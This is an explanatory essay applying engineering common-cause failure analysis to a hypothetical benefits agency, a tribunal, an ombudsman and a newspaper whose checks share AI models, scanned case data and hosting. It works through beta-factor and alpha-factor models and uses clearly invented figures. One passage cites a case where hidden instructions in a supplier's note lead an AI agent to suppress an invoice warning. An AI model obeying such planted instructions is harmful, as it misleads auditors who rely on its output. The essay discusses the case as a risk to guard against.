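# Common-cause failure analysis applied to institutions that depend on AI

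## Independent checks and how they fail together

Common-cause failure analysis is a branch of reliability engineering that studies how a single cause can disable several safeguards at once. Nuclear engineers developed most of its methods from the 1970s on, and standards for safety equipment in other industries now require some version of it. The same problem can affect institutions. A tribunal reviews a government agency's decisions, an auditor examines a company's accounts, and a newspaper investigates both. The public benefits from having several such bodies only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If they come to depend on the same AI models, data and computing services, they may start to make the same ones.

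In engineering, redundancy means having more components than a job needs, so that the job still gets done if one fails. Here, a *check* is a person, body or system whose task is to catch another's errors, and a *miss* is its failure to catch one. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently of each other, the second catches 90% of the errors that got past the first, and the pair lets through 1% of all errors. If they always miss the same errors, the second adds nothing and the pair lets through 10%. An inspector who measured each check separately would find the same 10% miss rate in both cases.

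The inspector needs to measure the two checks together. Write A for a miss by the first check and B for a miss by the second. The misses are independent if P(A and B) = P(A)P(B), and dependent otherwise. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* distinguishes positive dependence, where joint failures are more frequent than this product, from negative dependence, where they are rarer. Negative dependence could arise if one reviewer is good with medical evidence and weak on arithmetic and the other has the opposite strengths, and together they might let through less than 1%. Common-cause failures are a case of positive dependence.

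Multiplying probabilities quickly produces tiny numbers, so wrongly assuming independence can understate the risk by a large factor. In a lecture for engineers, Zio (2025) considers a system of parallel components that works as long as one of them does. Each component fails with probability 0.2, and he asks how many are needed to bring the system's failure probability below one in ten billion. Multiplication gives fifteen. But the components share a power supply that fails with probability 1 in 100,000, and adding components cannot make the system more reliable than its supply. The true failure probability is about 300,000 times the calculated one. Seven components would be enough to reduce the risk from the components to about the level of the supply, and the other eight add very little.

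### What counts as a common-cause failure

Rausand and Lundteigen note that after almost five decades of work the field still has no generally accepted definition. The most practical one is in the guide to modelling common-cause failures that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American reactor regulator, issued in 1998 as NUREG/CR-5485. It has four criteria:

1. Two or more components fail, or have a defect that would have made them fail on a *demand*, an occasion on which they have to work.
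2. The failures fall close enough together in time to put the system's task in doubt.
3. They result from a single shared cause and a coupling factor.
4. Each failure lies inside the boundary that the analyst has drawn around the component.

Under the first criterion, a hidden defect in two standby pumps counts from the day someone finds it, even if no emergency ever comes. Other definitions are narrower. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, also requires that the failures bring down the whole system. If two checks out of four missed an error for the same reason and a third caught it, that would be a common-cause failure under the 1998 criteria but not under IEC 61508. The wider definition is more useful for institutions, because people can learn from the two misses before an error gets past all four checks.

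The third criterion contains two ideas that engineers distinguish. A *root cause* is the reason a single component failed, and a *coupling factor* is the shared feature that lets one root cause reach several components. In an example from the 1998 guide, technicians using one calibration procedure incorrectly set two relief valves, which open to release excess pressure. The wrong setting is the root cause, and it would explain the failure equally well in a plant with only one valve. The shared procedure is the coupling factor because it led to the same fault in both valves. If each valve had its own procedure, written by a different engineer, someone could still get a setting wrong, but one mistake would no longer affect both valves.

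Coupling factors are often mundane. Rausand and Lundteigen's list includes the same design, software, maintenance staff and room. An earlier guide, the NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988), divides them into functional, spatial and human kinds. In one of the real cases it describes, a plant's emergency water injection system did not start because the motors on its valves were too small to open them against the pressure from the pumps. The undersized motor was the root cause, and every valve had one because the valves were identical. Routine tests had not revealed the fault before the system was needed. Two institutional checks could similarly pass their audits for years if the auditors never happened to use the kind of case that both get wrong.

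It seems natural to answer all this by buying better components, or training better reviewers. That does reduce failures, but it need not reduce the share of them that is common. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of two checks misses 10% of errors, that 2% of errors defeat both through some shared cause, and that the remaining misses are independent. The pair lets through about 2.7%. Training then brings each check's separate misses down from 8% to 3% and leaves the shared cause alone. Each check now misses 5%, half as many as before, yet the pair still lets through 2.1%, and the common share of each check's misses has doubled from a fifth to two fifths. (That share, for a group that fails as a whole, is what engineers call the beta factor.)

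Something similar happened in reactors, where dependent failures grew in relative importance. Rubel (1976), in *Tiger in the Fault Tree Jungle*, saw this growth as a measure of how well engineers had dealt with independent failures, and the NRC made the same point twelve years later. This doesn't always happen, because a measure that removes root causes, such as sturdier equipment or better training on the cases that defeat both checks, can reduce both common and separate failures. Keeping components apart or making them different acts on the coupling factor instead.

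### Known links and the causes left over

Zio's power supply is an example of a *functional dependency*, a known link by which one component cannot work unless another does. The NRC distinguishes a failed component, which needs repair or replacement, from a functionally unavailable one, which is in working order but lacks an input such as electricity, a signal or cooling water. Analysts model these links explicitly in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it. The power supply appears in the tree with its own probability of failure.

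If analysts know what causes a failure, their model should include that cause rather than treat the failure's timing as random, as a review of the Browns Ferry accident shows. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Seven of the reactor's eleven relief valves failed early, and the last four failed after five and a half hours. Analysts working on the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which estimated accident risks at American plants, treated the timing of that last failure as random and calculated a 63% chance that it would have come sooner. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) objected that the four valves ran on compressed air from one shared reservoir, which had run out after frequent use. They noted that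 the same method would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

Some functional dependencies are missing from the drawings. At the Peach Bottom plant in 1977, staff had connected the compressed-air starters of two emergency diesel generators to the starter of a third to work around an earlier fault. When they later took the third generator out of service for maintenance, the other two lost their air and could not start, so three of the plant's four generators were out of action.

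Analysts cannot draw a branch for every misprinted procedure or badly chosen lubricant that might affect two pumps. After putting the explicit links in the tree, they therefore add one event for each *common-cause group*, a set of components they judge liable to fail together because they share coupling factors. This event represents all the shared causes the model leaves out, and its probability comes from a parameter that analysts estimate from operating records. They must avoid counting the same incident twice, once as a failed power supply and again in the parameter.

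The NRC's 1988 guide has figures for 2,654 events involving reactor components between 1972 and 1981, of which 422 were dependent and only 113 were common-cause events. The common-cause share varied with the equipment, at 11 of 72 events for the breakers that shut a reactor down and 5 of 255 for auxiliary feedwater pumps. The NRC warned against using such totals directly in the analysis of a particular plant, since an event at one site may be impossible at another.

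### From the 1970s to the 1998 guide

NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by the agency's historian Tom Wellock, traces the methods to an attempt to convince the public that reactors were safe. By 1971 NASA and the aircraft manufacturers had fault trees that engineers could adapt to reactors, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, put Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of its own staff in charge of the 1975 study. The study had an appendix on "common-mode failures", the usual term at the time. In selected cases its analysts used a "square root method", taking the geometric mean of the answer for full independence and the answer for full dependence. For the two checks above, that would give about 3.2%, a figure not based on any evidence about the checks. Also in 1975, the engineer Karl Fleming introduced the beta factor. Rubel, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory,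 wrote the next year that he saw few serious efforts to analyse such failures formally. He also doubted that fault trees would have uncovered most of the cases he reviewed, though their causes were fairly obvious to an engineer who looked for them. Lewis and colleagues endorsed the general method in 1978 but faulted the study for "inadequate treatment of common cause failure" and for understating its uncertainty. The NRC accepted their findings, and risk assessment fell out of favour until the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. That accident involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as important.

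Practice remained uneven. Of two American plant studies from 1983 and 1984, one estimated common-cause parameters from 500 reactor-years of data and the other left common causes out. In 1984 and 1985, ten teams from eight countries analysed the same emergency feedwater system, at the Grohnde plant in West Germany, to see how much their answers would differ. Most of the variation the analysts introduced came from the qualitative phase, when they decided what could fail together and why. Once they had settled that and read the failure records the same way, the choice of formula made little difference. The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, built these lessons into the 1988 guide, and the 1998 guide followed.

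### A wrongly refused benefit claim

These ideas can be applied to a hypothetical benefits agency that refuses a claim from someone who is entitled to the money. Four checks could catch the error, and each might plausibly use AI.

| Check | How it might use AI | What counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review by a second official | The official works from an AI summary of the file | The official upholds the refusal |
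| Tribunal | Clerks prepare the judge's digest of the papers with AI | The tribunal dismisses the appeal |
| Ombudsman | Staff use AI to sort complaints by likely merit | Staff close the complaint without finding the error |
| Newspaper | Reporters have a model search many refusals for signs of error | The paper has the case in its material and does not report the error |

A check faces a demand when it receives a case containing an error. If a claimant gives up after the internal review, the tribunal faces no demand and has missed nothing, although the error stands. A tribunal that overturns a correct refusal has made a different kind of mistake, not a miss. The same event can be a failure under one success criterion and not under another, so the NRC's advice to state the criterion first is worth following. For example, an ombudsman who can examine only how the agency handled a claim, and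 not whether it applied the law correctly, does not miss a legal error outside that power.

The four checks also differ from pumps because they may happen in sequence. The tribunal sees only refusals that the internal reviewer has upheld, so its miss rate on those cases is the conditional probability P(B given A), which may be much higher than its miss rate on a random sample of wrong refusals. If every case reached all four checks and each missed 10% of errors independently, one wrong refusal in 10,000 would survive, compared with one in ten if all four missed the same cases. A real system falls between those figures, depending partly on how often the AI models behind the checks make the same mistakes, which researchers have begun to measure.

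Suppose the reviewing official and the tribunal's clerks use the same model, and it leaves the same doctor's letter out of both summaries. The official upholds the refusal and the judge dismisses the appeal. The omission is the root cause and the shared model is the coupling factor. If the company that hosts the model had an outage instead, both offices would know at once that they had no summary, and an analyst would include the outage in the fault tree as a functional dependency. When the letter is missing, both offices keep working with no sign that anything is wrong.

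## Mapping the models, data and infrastructure that checks share

The reviewing official's office and the tribunal have different buildings, staff and budgets, and an outsider might never learn that both summarise their files with the same model. The NRC's 1998 guide divides common-cause failure analysis into three phases. In the first, a screening analysis, analysts define the system, draw its fault tree and identify groups of components that could fail together. In the second, they study those groups closely, reading operating records and comparing possible causes with the defences already in place. In the third, they estimate probabilities from data. Mapping shared models, data and infrastructure belongs to the first two phases, where the ten teams at Grohnde disagreed most.

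### From a boundary to a list of cut sets

Analysts first set a boundary and a success criterion. For the hypothetical benefits agency, the criterion could be that at least one of the four checks catches a wrong refusal that reaches all of them. The boundary includes each body's staff, their AI tools and any direct or indirect supplier of those tools whose faults could change what the staff read. It excludes claimants who give up and legal errors that the ombudsman has no power to examine.

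The analysts then list the components inside the boundary and tabulate the coupling factors among them. The 1998 guide sorts these factors into three categories. Hardware-based factors include a common design or manufacturer, and operation-based factors include common staff, procedures and maintenance schedules. Environment-based factors include a common location or a common fluid. For example, two pumps in separate buildings can both clog if they draw dirty water from the same pond.

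Analysts must judge how many of these features components need to share to form one common-cause group. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, guidance on the agency's own plant models, acknowledges that modellers had no rule for when a different manufacturer justifies leaving a component out. It proposes grouping two diesel generators if analysts consider them similar enough to use the same failure data for both. This applies even if they come from different makers, because the makers may still use much the same design. A generator that needs its own failure data stays out. The NRC concedes that this leaves out some real risk, since the excluded generator may still have the same maintenance crew and surroundings as the others. Overlapping groups overstate the risk by counting some shared failures more than once. One plant's models had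 this problem, with seven groups for five diesel generators, and would have one group under the new rule.

Once the groups are settled, analysts draw the fault tree, starting with the unwanted outcome at the top and working down through two kinds of gate. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen to produce the event above, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Redundancy appears as an AND gate, because every redundant component must fail before the system does.

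Analysts derive the *minimal cut sets* from the finished tree. A cut set is a set of failures that together produce the unwanted outcome, and it is minimal if every failure in it is necessary. A cut set of size one is a single failure that produces the outcome by itself. Zio's parallel system has two minimal cut sets, one consisting of the failure of the power supply and the other of the failure of all fifteen components.

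Aviation regulators treat such single failures as a problem in their own right, however rare they are. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, a catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it. Wrongly refusing someone a benefit is less serious than an air crash, but an institution could sensibly take the same approach and look for cut sets of size one before calculating anything.

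The last step is screening, in which analysts drop the cut sets that contribute very little to the total. They give common-cause events deliberately high probabilities at this stage, to avoid dropping a group unless it would hardly matter even under pessimistic assumptions.

### Looking for links that the diagram leaves out

Analysts mostly draw fault trees from system diagrams, which show how components connect but not which ones sit next to each other. The FAA warns that safety estimates often assume systems are independent when in practice they may not be, and it wants specific studies to check. It divides these studies into zonal safety analysis, particular risk analysis and common mode analysis. The engineering association SAE International provides methods in *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), the current version of a document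 first issued in 1996. It considers the processes usable in many other applications.

In a zonal safety analysis, engineers inspect everything in an aircraft, one compartment at a time, whether or not the systems are related. Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt (2014), in *On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis*, describe how Saab, the Swedish manufacturer, did this for military aircraft. Its engineers found batteries so close to fuel pipes and a fuel tank that an overheating battery could have caused an explosion. They also found pipes from redundant hydraulic systems running through the same clamp. A fault tree would probably not have included either problem, because batteries have no functional link to fuel and a clamp does not appear in a hydraulic diagram. Saab used to inspect finished aircraft, where engineers could hardly see into the tight spaces and changes were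 expensive. Its engineers now work from three-dimensional drawings early in the design. They once treated the whole aircraft as a single zone to find wires that ran through different compartments but had only a wall between them.

For institutions, the closest equivalent of a zone is a hosting environment. A tribunal's document store and a newspaper's archive serve unrelated purposes, but if one data centre holds both, a mistake by its operator could affect both.

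In a particular risk analysis, engineers take one outside event, such as a fire or a bird strike, and trace everything it could damage across zones and systems. An institution could do the same for a developer withdrawing a model at short notice. In a fault tree, that event would appear only under the components somebody had thought to attach it to. Attacks need separate analysis because the SAE guidelines exclude security threats. Attacks matter particularly for AI tools that read other people's documents. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose a scheme for grading the independence of AI audits. In one of their examples, hidden instructions in a supplier's note make an AI agent suppress a warning about an invoice. They expect the same note to tend to deceive a second agent built on the same model family.

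Common mode analysis tests the AND gates in an existing fault tree. For each gate, Saab's engineers wrote down the independence it assumed, for example that no single failure should prevent both the manual and the automatic activation of an emergency battery. They then checked a list of features that the gate's inputs might share, including software, connectors, location and manufacturer. For the battery, they found two circuit breakers that used the same technology and came from the same manufacturer. They accepted the design anyway because the vendor had analysed such defects and the breakers' failure rates met the requirements. That reasoning holds only if it would be acceptable for both breakers to fail together as often as one fails, since the rate of joint failure cannot be calculated from their separate rates alone.

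An analyst can do the same exercise for the benefit case by listing what the official and the tribunal have in common. This tests the tree's assumption that no single fault will make both of them overlook a doctor's letter.

### An inventory for the benefit case

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the word "substrate" for the technical components whose failures an AI system inherits. They list the foundation model's family and version, the data used to fine-tune and align it, its tools and connectors, its guardrails and its hosting. A model family here means models from one developer that share a design or training lineage. Bodies that decide cases also need to list the instructions staff give the model, the sources it retrieves, the case data, the login service and the update schedule.

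These entries fit the categories of the 1998 guide fairly well. The model and its training data correspond to a component's design, and the vendor to its manufacturer. Instructions and updates are part of operation. The environment includes the cloud host, the login service, and the case data and retrieved documents, which pass through the tools as water passes through pumps. The entries below are invented for illustration.

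| Item | Internal review | Tribunal | Ombudsman | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model family and version | Family A, latest | Family A, latest | Not disclosed | Family B, latest |
| Training data | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Instructions | Written by the agency | Vendor's template | Vendor's template | Written by reporters |
| Retrieval sources | Agency manual | Case-law database | Agency manual | Press archive |
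| Case data | Agency's scanned file | Agency's scanned file | Agency's scanned file | Agency's scanned file, released to the paper |
| Vendor | Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 | Vendor 3 | Developer of B |
| Cloud host | Host X | Host X | Host X | Host Y |
| Identity service (login) | Government login | Government login | Own | Own |
| Update schedule | Automatic | Automatic | Quarterly | Automatic |

Two of the four vendors resell the same model, so a procurement office that looked only at the vendor row might think the checks were more diverse than they are. Reactors have had this problem with much simpler parts. In 1998, a motor-driven pump and a turbine-driven pump at one American plant both had failures of their packing, the material that seals the shaft. The plant used two kinds of pump so that one cause would not stop both, but the pumps contained a similar part. The NRC does not recommend modelling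 such shared parts explicitly, because there is so little data, and advises analysts to treat them as an uncertainty instead.

The case-data row is worse than the model row. All four bodies work from the file that the agency scanned, so a scanning fault can both cause an error and hide it. If the scanning software drops the page with the doctor's letter, the agency refuses the claim for lack of medical evidence, and every later reader receives a file in which the refusal looks correct.

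Incomplete records of this kind occur in practice. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that a company monitoring 3,413 public addresses had to exclude 82 because its software might have read them only in part. In 74 of those cases, the reading had stopped exactly at the software's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The company could have signed and certified each record, and the signature would have been valid for the part it had read. Replacing the AI model with a different one, or with a simple rule-based program, would not help, because anything that reads through the same connector is subject to the connector's faults, just as a careful judge is limited by the scanned file.

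To put this into a fault tree, let D stand for the dropped page and M for an omission by model family A that affects both the official's summary and the clerks' digest. M is the common-cause event for those two summaries. Let R, T, O and N stand for separate misses by the reviewing official, the tribunal, the ombudsman and the newspaper. The wrong refusal survives if

(D or M or R) and (D or M or T) and (D or O) and (D or N).

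D appears in every bracket, so it is sufficient alone. Without D, O and N must both happen, along with either M or both R and T. That gives three minimal cut sets. The probabilities below are again illustrative and assume 2% for M, 8% each for R and T, 5% for O and 10% for N.

| Minimal cut set | Size | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 in 50 |
| M, O, N | 3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| R, T, O, N | 4 | about 1 in 31,000 |

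D should be calculated as a share of wrong refusals, not of all claims, because the checks face a demand only when there is an error to catch. Suppose that in every 1,000 claims the software loses one decisive page, and the agency wrongly refuses 50 claims for all reasons combined. The fault then affects one claim in 1,000 but one wrong refusal in 50, so D is one in 50. An analyst who instead used the one-in-1,000 figure from the software's test report would understate the risk by a factor of twenty.

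On these numbers, nearly all the risk comes from D, and a perfect summarising tool for the tribunal would lower the total by less than 1%. It would be cheaper to send claimants the file as the tribunal received it and ask whether anything is missing. A failure would then also require the claimant to overlook the gap, so the cut set would grow from one event to two. A tribunal that takes papers directly from claimants already has some of this protection.

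Before screening out the set with four events, an analyst should check again whether those events are separate. According to the inventory, the ombudsman's tool and the official's tool both retrieve the agency's manual. If the manual misstates a rule, O and R are no longer independent, and multiplying their probabilities underestimates the probability that both occur.

### One digital failure that affects several functions

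As nuclear plants replace analogue controls with digital ones, engineers have run into confusion because people use "digital common-cause failure" to mean two different things. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, the NRC and the University of California, Los Angeles. An *internal* failure occurs when redundant trains, meaning parallel sets of equipment for the same job, fail together inside a digital system, for instance because redundant software in each of them goes wrong. An *external* failure is one digital fault that affects several other components, possibly in different systems with different functions.

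By the traditional definition, only the internal kind is a common-cause failure. Ma and colleagues class the external kind as a functional dependency and want analysts to model it explicitly. In the benefit case, suppose the agency has two AI tools read every file and compares their results. If both tools leave out the same letter, the failure is internal, and the analyst covers it with a common-cause event. If the government login service fails, the official cannot open the summarising tool, the tribunal's clerks cannot prepare a digest, and staff in another department cannot issue payments. This failure is external. The scanning fault is also external, and it affects the original decision as well as all four checks.

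Folding the login service into a general allowance for shared causes hides a link that anyone could look up and perhaps remove. If the login failure is modelled as an explicit event, its probability can be taken from outage records. It also needs its own success criterion, because an outage usually delays a decision and does not let an error through unless a deadline for appeal expires in the meantime.

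External failures are easy to overlook when each organisation assesses only its own systems. The FAA cautions that failures classed individually as minor can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. An agency, a tribunal and an ombudsman could each reasonably rate the loss of a summarising tool as minor, but nobody would have assessed the effect of all three losing one at the same time.

The records have the same weakness. The NRC's database codes common-cause events by reactor unit and component, so analysts can infer a failure that crosses units or systems only by comparing reports. The NRC leaves common-cause failures across systems out of its plant models, partly because the groups would be too large for current methods, and it admits that this understates the risk. Ma and colleagues describe a plan to widen the search from single reactors to whole sites, though only for diesel generators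 and some cooling-water equipment. If the official and the tribunal overlooked the same letter, each body's log would at best contain one miss, and somebody would have to compare the two logs to see that the misses had a common cause.

### Suppliers that do not disclose

The ombudsman's model is missing from the inventory because the vendor has not named it. Such nondisclosure is the main obstacle to mapping AI dependencies. An engineer can open a pump and inspect the packing, but the buyer of an AI product may have only the vendor's description. Even in nuclear regulation, the NRC notes that its modellers lack some of the plant information they would need to evaluate coupling factors in detail.

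Ghanem and Al-Bander handle missing information with the rule that "unknown is not independent". They grade the technical separation between an auditor's AI and the system under audit from 0 (the same model and version, with the same tools and hosting) to 3 (no shared learned component and an independent path to the data). If either party withholds its lineage, the grade cannot exceed 1, the level for different model versions with common tools, guardrails or hosting. Even a 1 may be too generous, since the undisclosed system could be identical. They define lineage as the configuration actually running, not just the product's name, because a package can silently load fewer rules than its version number implies. An outside party would confirm the configuration from an attested runtime, a computing environment that can prove which software it is running. Without that proof, the scheme relies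 on suppliers to tell the truth.

The rule has a precedent in aviation. If an applicant cannot validate a safety-critical assumption, the FAA wants a more conservative analysis or design, or evidence that the conclusion would hold despite the uncertainty.

In the benefit case, an analyst following the rule would assume that the ombudsman's tool also comes from family A, and that an omission by that family defeats all three official bodies. The cut set M, O, N then shrinks to M and N, and its illustrative probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. This is a pessimistic assumption, not an estimate, but it gives the ombudsman a reason to press the vendor to say which family the tool uses. If it is family B, the ombudsman shares a model with the newspaper, and the analyst has to add a different common-cause event. The tree would stay as drawn only if the tool came from a third family and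 models from different families make different mistakes.

Treating every unknown as shared can also make the map useless. None of the four bodies in the table knows what data its model was trained on, so this rule would put all four tools in one group whatever anyone bought, and the analyst could not tell a better arrangement from a worse one. It seems more sensible to apply the rule only to facts that a vendor could easily supply, such as the model family and the host. For training data, researchers should instead measure how often the models fail on the same cases.

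Official guidance does not yet require this much. Under the British government's 2026 risk-management toolkit for public-sector AI, teams address risks through testing by people "independent from the AI project team" and through logs that make a system auditable. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the toolkit does not specify how independent the testers should be or how much a log proves. A department could apparently comply by having colleagues from another team test its summarising tool with a second tool built on the same model. Testing inside one department also would not reveal that the tribunal hearing appeals against its decisions had bought the same model from another vendor.

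## The beta factor and the models that refine it

The benefit case used an invented figure, a 2% chance that model family A would leave the same fact out of two summaries. Analysts of real plants calculate such figures with parametric models, formulas that combine the failure probability of a single component with one or more ratios. O'Connor and Mosleh explain in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment of Common Cause* that joint failures are rare, so analysts measure how often a single component fails in their own system and take the ratios from pooled records.

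Karl Fleming's beta factor is among the oldest of these models and needs only one ratio. Let Q be the probability that a component fails on a demand. The model assumes that a share β of Q comes from causes that fail every component in the group, and that the rest comes from causes that affect one component only. The common part is then βQ and the independent part is (1 − β)Q. Three redundant components all fail if the common cause occurs or if each of them fails separately:

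P(all three fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

The exact figure is very slightly lower, because both things can happen on the same demand.

Suppose Q is 0.01 and β is 0.05. The common part is 0.0005, and the cube of the independent part is less than one in a million. All three components therefore fail together about 5 times in 10,000 demands, compared with 1 in a million if their failures were independent.

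| Components | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.90 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 5.01 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 5.00 in 10,000 |

Adding a fourth component lowers the risk by less than 0.2%. Halving β would reduce it by almost half, which no number of extra components could do.

Rausand points out in the lecture slides *Common Cause Failures* that β is also a conditional probability. If one component has failed, β is the chance that a common cause was responsible. In that case, the model implies that the others have failed too. With the numbers above, finding one failed pump raises the chance that the pump next to it has failed from 1% to nearly 6%.

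He also criticises how people use the model to evaluate improvements. Suppose that two checks each miss 10% of errors and that half of those misses have a common cause. A reform then halves the common misses, from 5% to 2.5%, and leaves the separate misses at 5%. An analyst might model this by lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 and keeping Q at 10%. The formula would then wrongly raise the separate misses to 7.5%, and the estimated share of errors that get past both checks would be about 3.1% instead of 2.75%. The analyst should have lowered Q as well. A variant called the C-factor model avoids this mistake by expressing common failures as a fraction of the independent ones, so removing common failures automatically lowers the total.

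### When only some of the components fail

The beta-factor model assumes that a failure involves either one component or the whole group. This assumption holds for a group of two. But in a group of four, the model counts a cause that disabled two pumps in β as if it had disabled all four, so it overstates the chance of losing the whole group.

An invented record contains 100 failure events in groups of three identical components. One component failed in 90 of the events, two failed in 7, and all three failed in 3. Of the 90 + 14 + 9 = 113 component failures, 23 happened in events where more than one component failed. An analyst who counts all 23 as common gets β = 23/113, or about 0.204, and the model gives a probability of 0.204Q for a triple failure. But only 9 of the 113 component failures were part of triple failures, which suggests a probability of 0.080Q.

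The multiple Greek letter model corrects this with a second ratio. β remains the share of component failures that involve at least one other component, and γ is the share of those that involve at least two others, here 9/23. For a group of three, the probabilities are:

- one particular component fails alone: Q₁ = (1 − β)Q
- one particular pair fails: Q₂ = ½β(1 − γ)Q
- all three fail: Q₃ = βγQ

The factor of one half appears because each component belongs to two pairs. Multiplying 23/113 by 9/23 gives 9/113, or about 0.080, which matches the 0.080Q estimated from the record. A group of four needs a third parameter, δ, and larger groups need more.

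The alpha-factor model, which Mosleh and Siu proposed in 1987, counts events instead of component failures. The alpha factors can be read straight off the record: α₁ = 0.90, α₂ = 0.07 and α₃ = 0.03. This convenience has helped to make it one of the most common models in the nuclear industry. Analysts still have to convert shares of events into probabilities. For a group of m components that staff test together, the probability that one particular set of k components fails is

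Qₖ = k / C(m − 1, k − 1) × αₖ / αₜ × Q

where C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of sets of that size to which a given component belongs, and αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃ + … is the average number of components that fail in an event. In the example αₜ is 1.13, and Q₃ is 3 × 0.03/1.13 × Q, or 0.080Q again. The two models agree because they summarise the same record in different ways.

The beta-factor model can also underestimate the probability of system failure. If a system needs two of its three components to work, as when three sensors vote, any double failure defeats it. The record has ten such events, which correspond to a probability of 0.265Q, but the beta-factor model still gives 0.204Q. *Use of the PDS method for railway applications*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, supplements β with a configuration factor that depends on how many components have to work. Panels of reviewers who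 decide by majority would need a similar correction.

The binomial failure rate model describes a process that might produce such a record. Shocks hit the whole group at random, and in each shock every component fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. Some versions add lethal shocks that always fail every component. A ratio of 3 triple failures to 7 double ones would fit a p of about 0.56 and about 17 shocks. About five of these shocks would have failed a single component and one or two would have failed none, so a few of the 90 single failures would also have had a shared cause. Rausand notes that calling such a shock a common-cause event is controversial but can be useful in some models. Difficulty functions, which researchers use for software, also let p vary from one input to the next.

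### Why the testing schedule matters

0.080Q applies only if staff tested all three components together. If they tested the components in turn, the same 100 events give a triple-failure probability of 0.03Q. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) explains the difference by counting what each kind of test can reveal.

In non-staggered testing, staff test the whole group in one session. If they found a triple failure in three of N sessions, the probability of a triple failure is 3/N. They also found 113 failures in 3N tests of single components, so Q is 113/(3N). Dividing 3/N by Q gives 9/113, or 0.080.

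In staggered testing, staff test one component at a time and examine the others only if it fails, so every recorded event includes a failure of the component whose turn it was. After N tests, Q is 100/N and the probability of a triple failure is 3/N, which makes the ratio 0.03. Staff discover a triple failure whichever component they test, but they discover a failure of component A alone only when they test A. Staggered records therefore contain more multiple failures relative to single ones, and analysts can correct for this by dividing the number of double events by two and triple events by three.

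| Model and record | All three fail from a common cause | At least two fail from a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Beta factor, β = 23/113 | 0.204Q | 0.204Q |
| Greek letters or alpha factors, components tested together | 0.080Q | 0.265Q |
| Alpha factors, components tested in turn | 0.030Q | 0.135Q |

The databases generally do not record which kind of test revealed a failure. Degonish could infer it for emergency diesel generators, because American plants test them in turn and must check the other generator within 24 hours if one fails. In the 2020 data, generators had about 145 independent failures to start and one event in which both generators in a pair failed. The raw estimate of α₂ is therefore 1 in 146, or 0.0068, and the correction for staggered testing halves it.

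One event is little evidence, so analysts combine it with a prior, a starting estimate based on wider experience. The prior here counts as about 23 events, including roughly half a double failure. Adding the generator data gives 1.47 double failures in 169 events, so α₂ is 0.0087, or 0.0057 after the correction for staggered testing. The correction lowers the probability that both generators fail to start by about a third, from 1.9 to 1.3 in 100,000. Degonish recommends using the non-staggered formula throughout and correcting the alpha factors only when analysts can show that the failures came from staggered tests.

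Institutions would have to make the same distinction. An auditor who planted an error in a file and followed it through the internal review, the tribunal and the ombudsman would get results resembling those of non-staggered testing. The results would be closer to staggered testing if each body audited itself in a different month and, whenever one found a miss, the others re-examined the same case. Without those re-examinations, every shared miss would look like a single one, and no alpha factor could be estimated.

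### Assigning beta without failure records

Most industries have no failure database like the NRC's. For them, Annex D of the sixth part of IEC 61508 offers a checklist of about 40 questions with yes-or-no answers. Rausand describes how it works. Each "yes" earns points in two columns, the analyst adds up both, and a table converts the total into a value of β. Better defences lead to a lower β. The questions cover eight topics:

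- physical separation
- diversity and redundancy
- the complexity and maturity of the design
- analysis and use of failure data
- procedures and the human interface
- competence, training and safety culture
- control of the environment
- environmental testing

The result lies between 0.5% and 5% for logic solvers, the processors that decide when a safety system should act, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as shut-off valves.

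A related checklist called BETAPLUS shows how such scoring works. *Appendix 10. Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, in *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, allows two programmable channels up to 85 points in the first column if they are on separate circuit boards, and up to 95 if they are in separate rooms or buildings. It allows up to 100 points for pairing an electronic channel with a mechanical or pneumatic one, and up to 70 for pairing a processor with hard-wired electronics.

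These points reflect engineering judgement. Govardhan Rao (2024), in *Facilitating β-Factor Estimation for Common Cause Failures of Safety-Related System*, counts 37 questions in the IEC checklist and notes that the checklist dates from 2010 and has no way to add defences for newer technology. The same questions serve every industry, although the dangers differ. The IEC, which publishes the standard, labels the annex "informative", meaning it is guidance, not a requirement, and limits it to hardware. A β of 2% from this checklist is a structured opinion about a design rather than a measurement, but it is easier to challenge than a bare guess because a critic can go through the answers one at a time.

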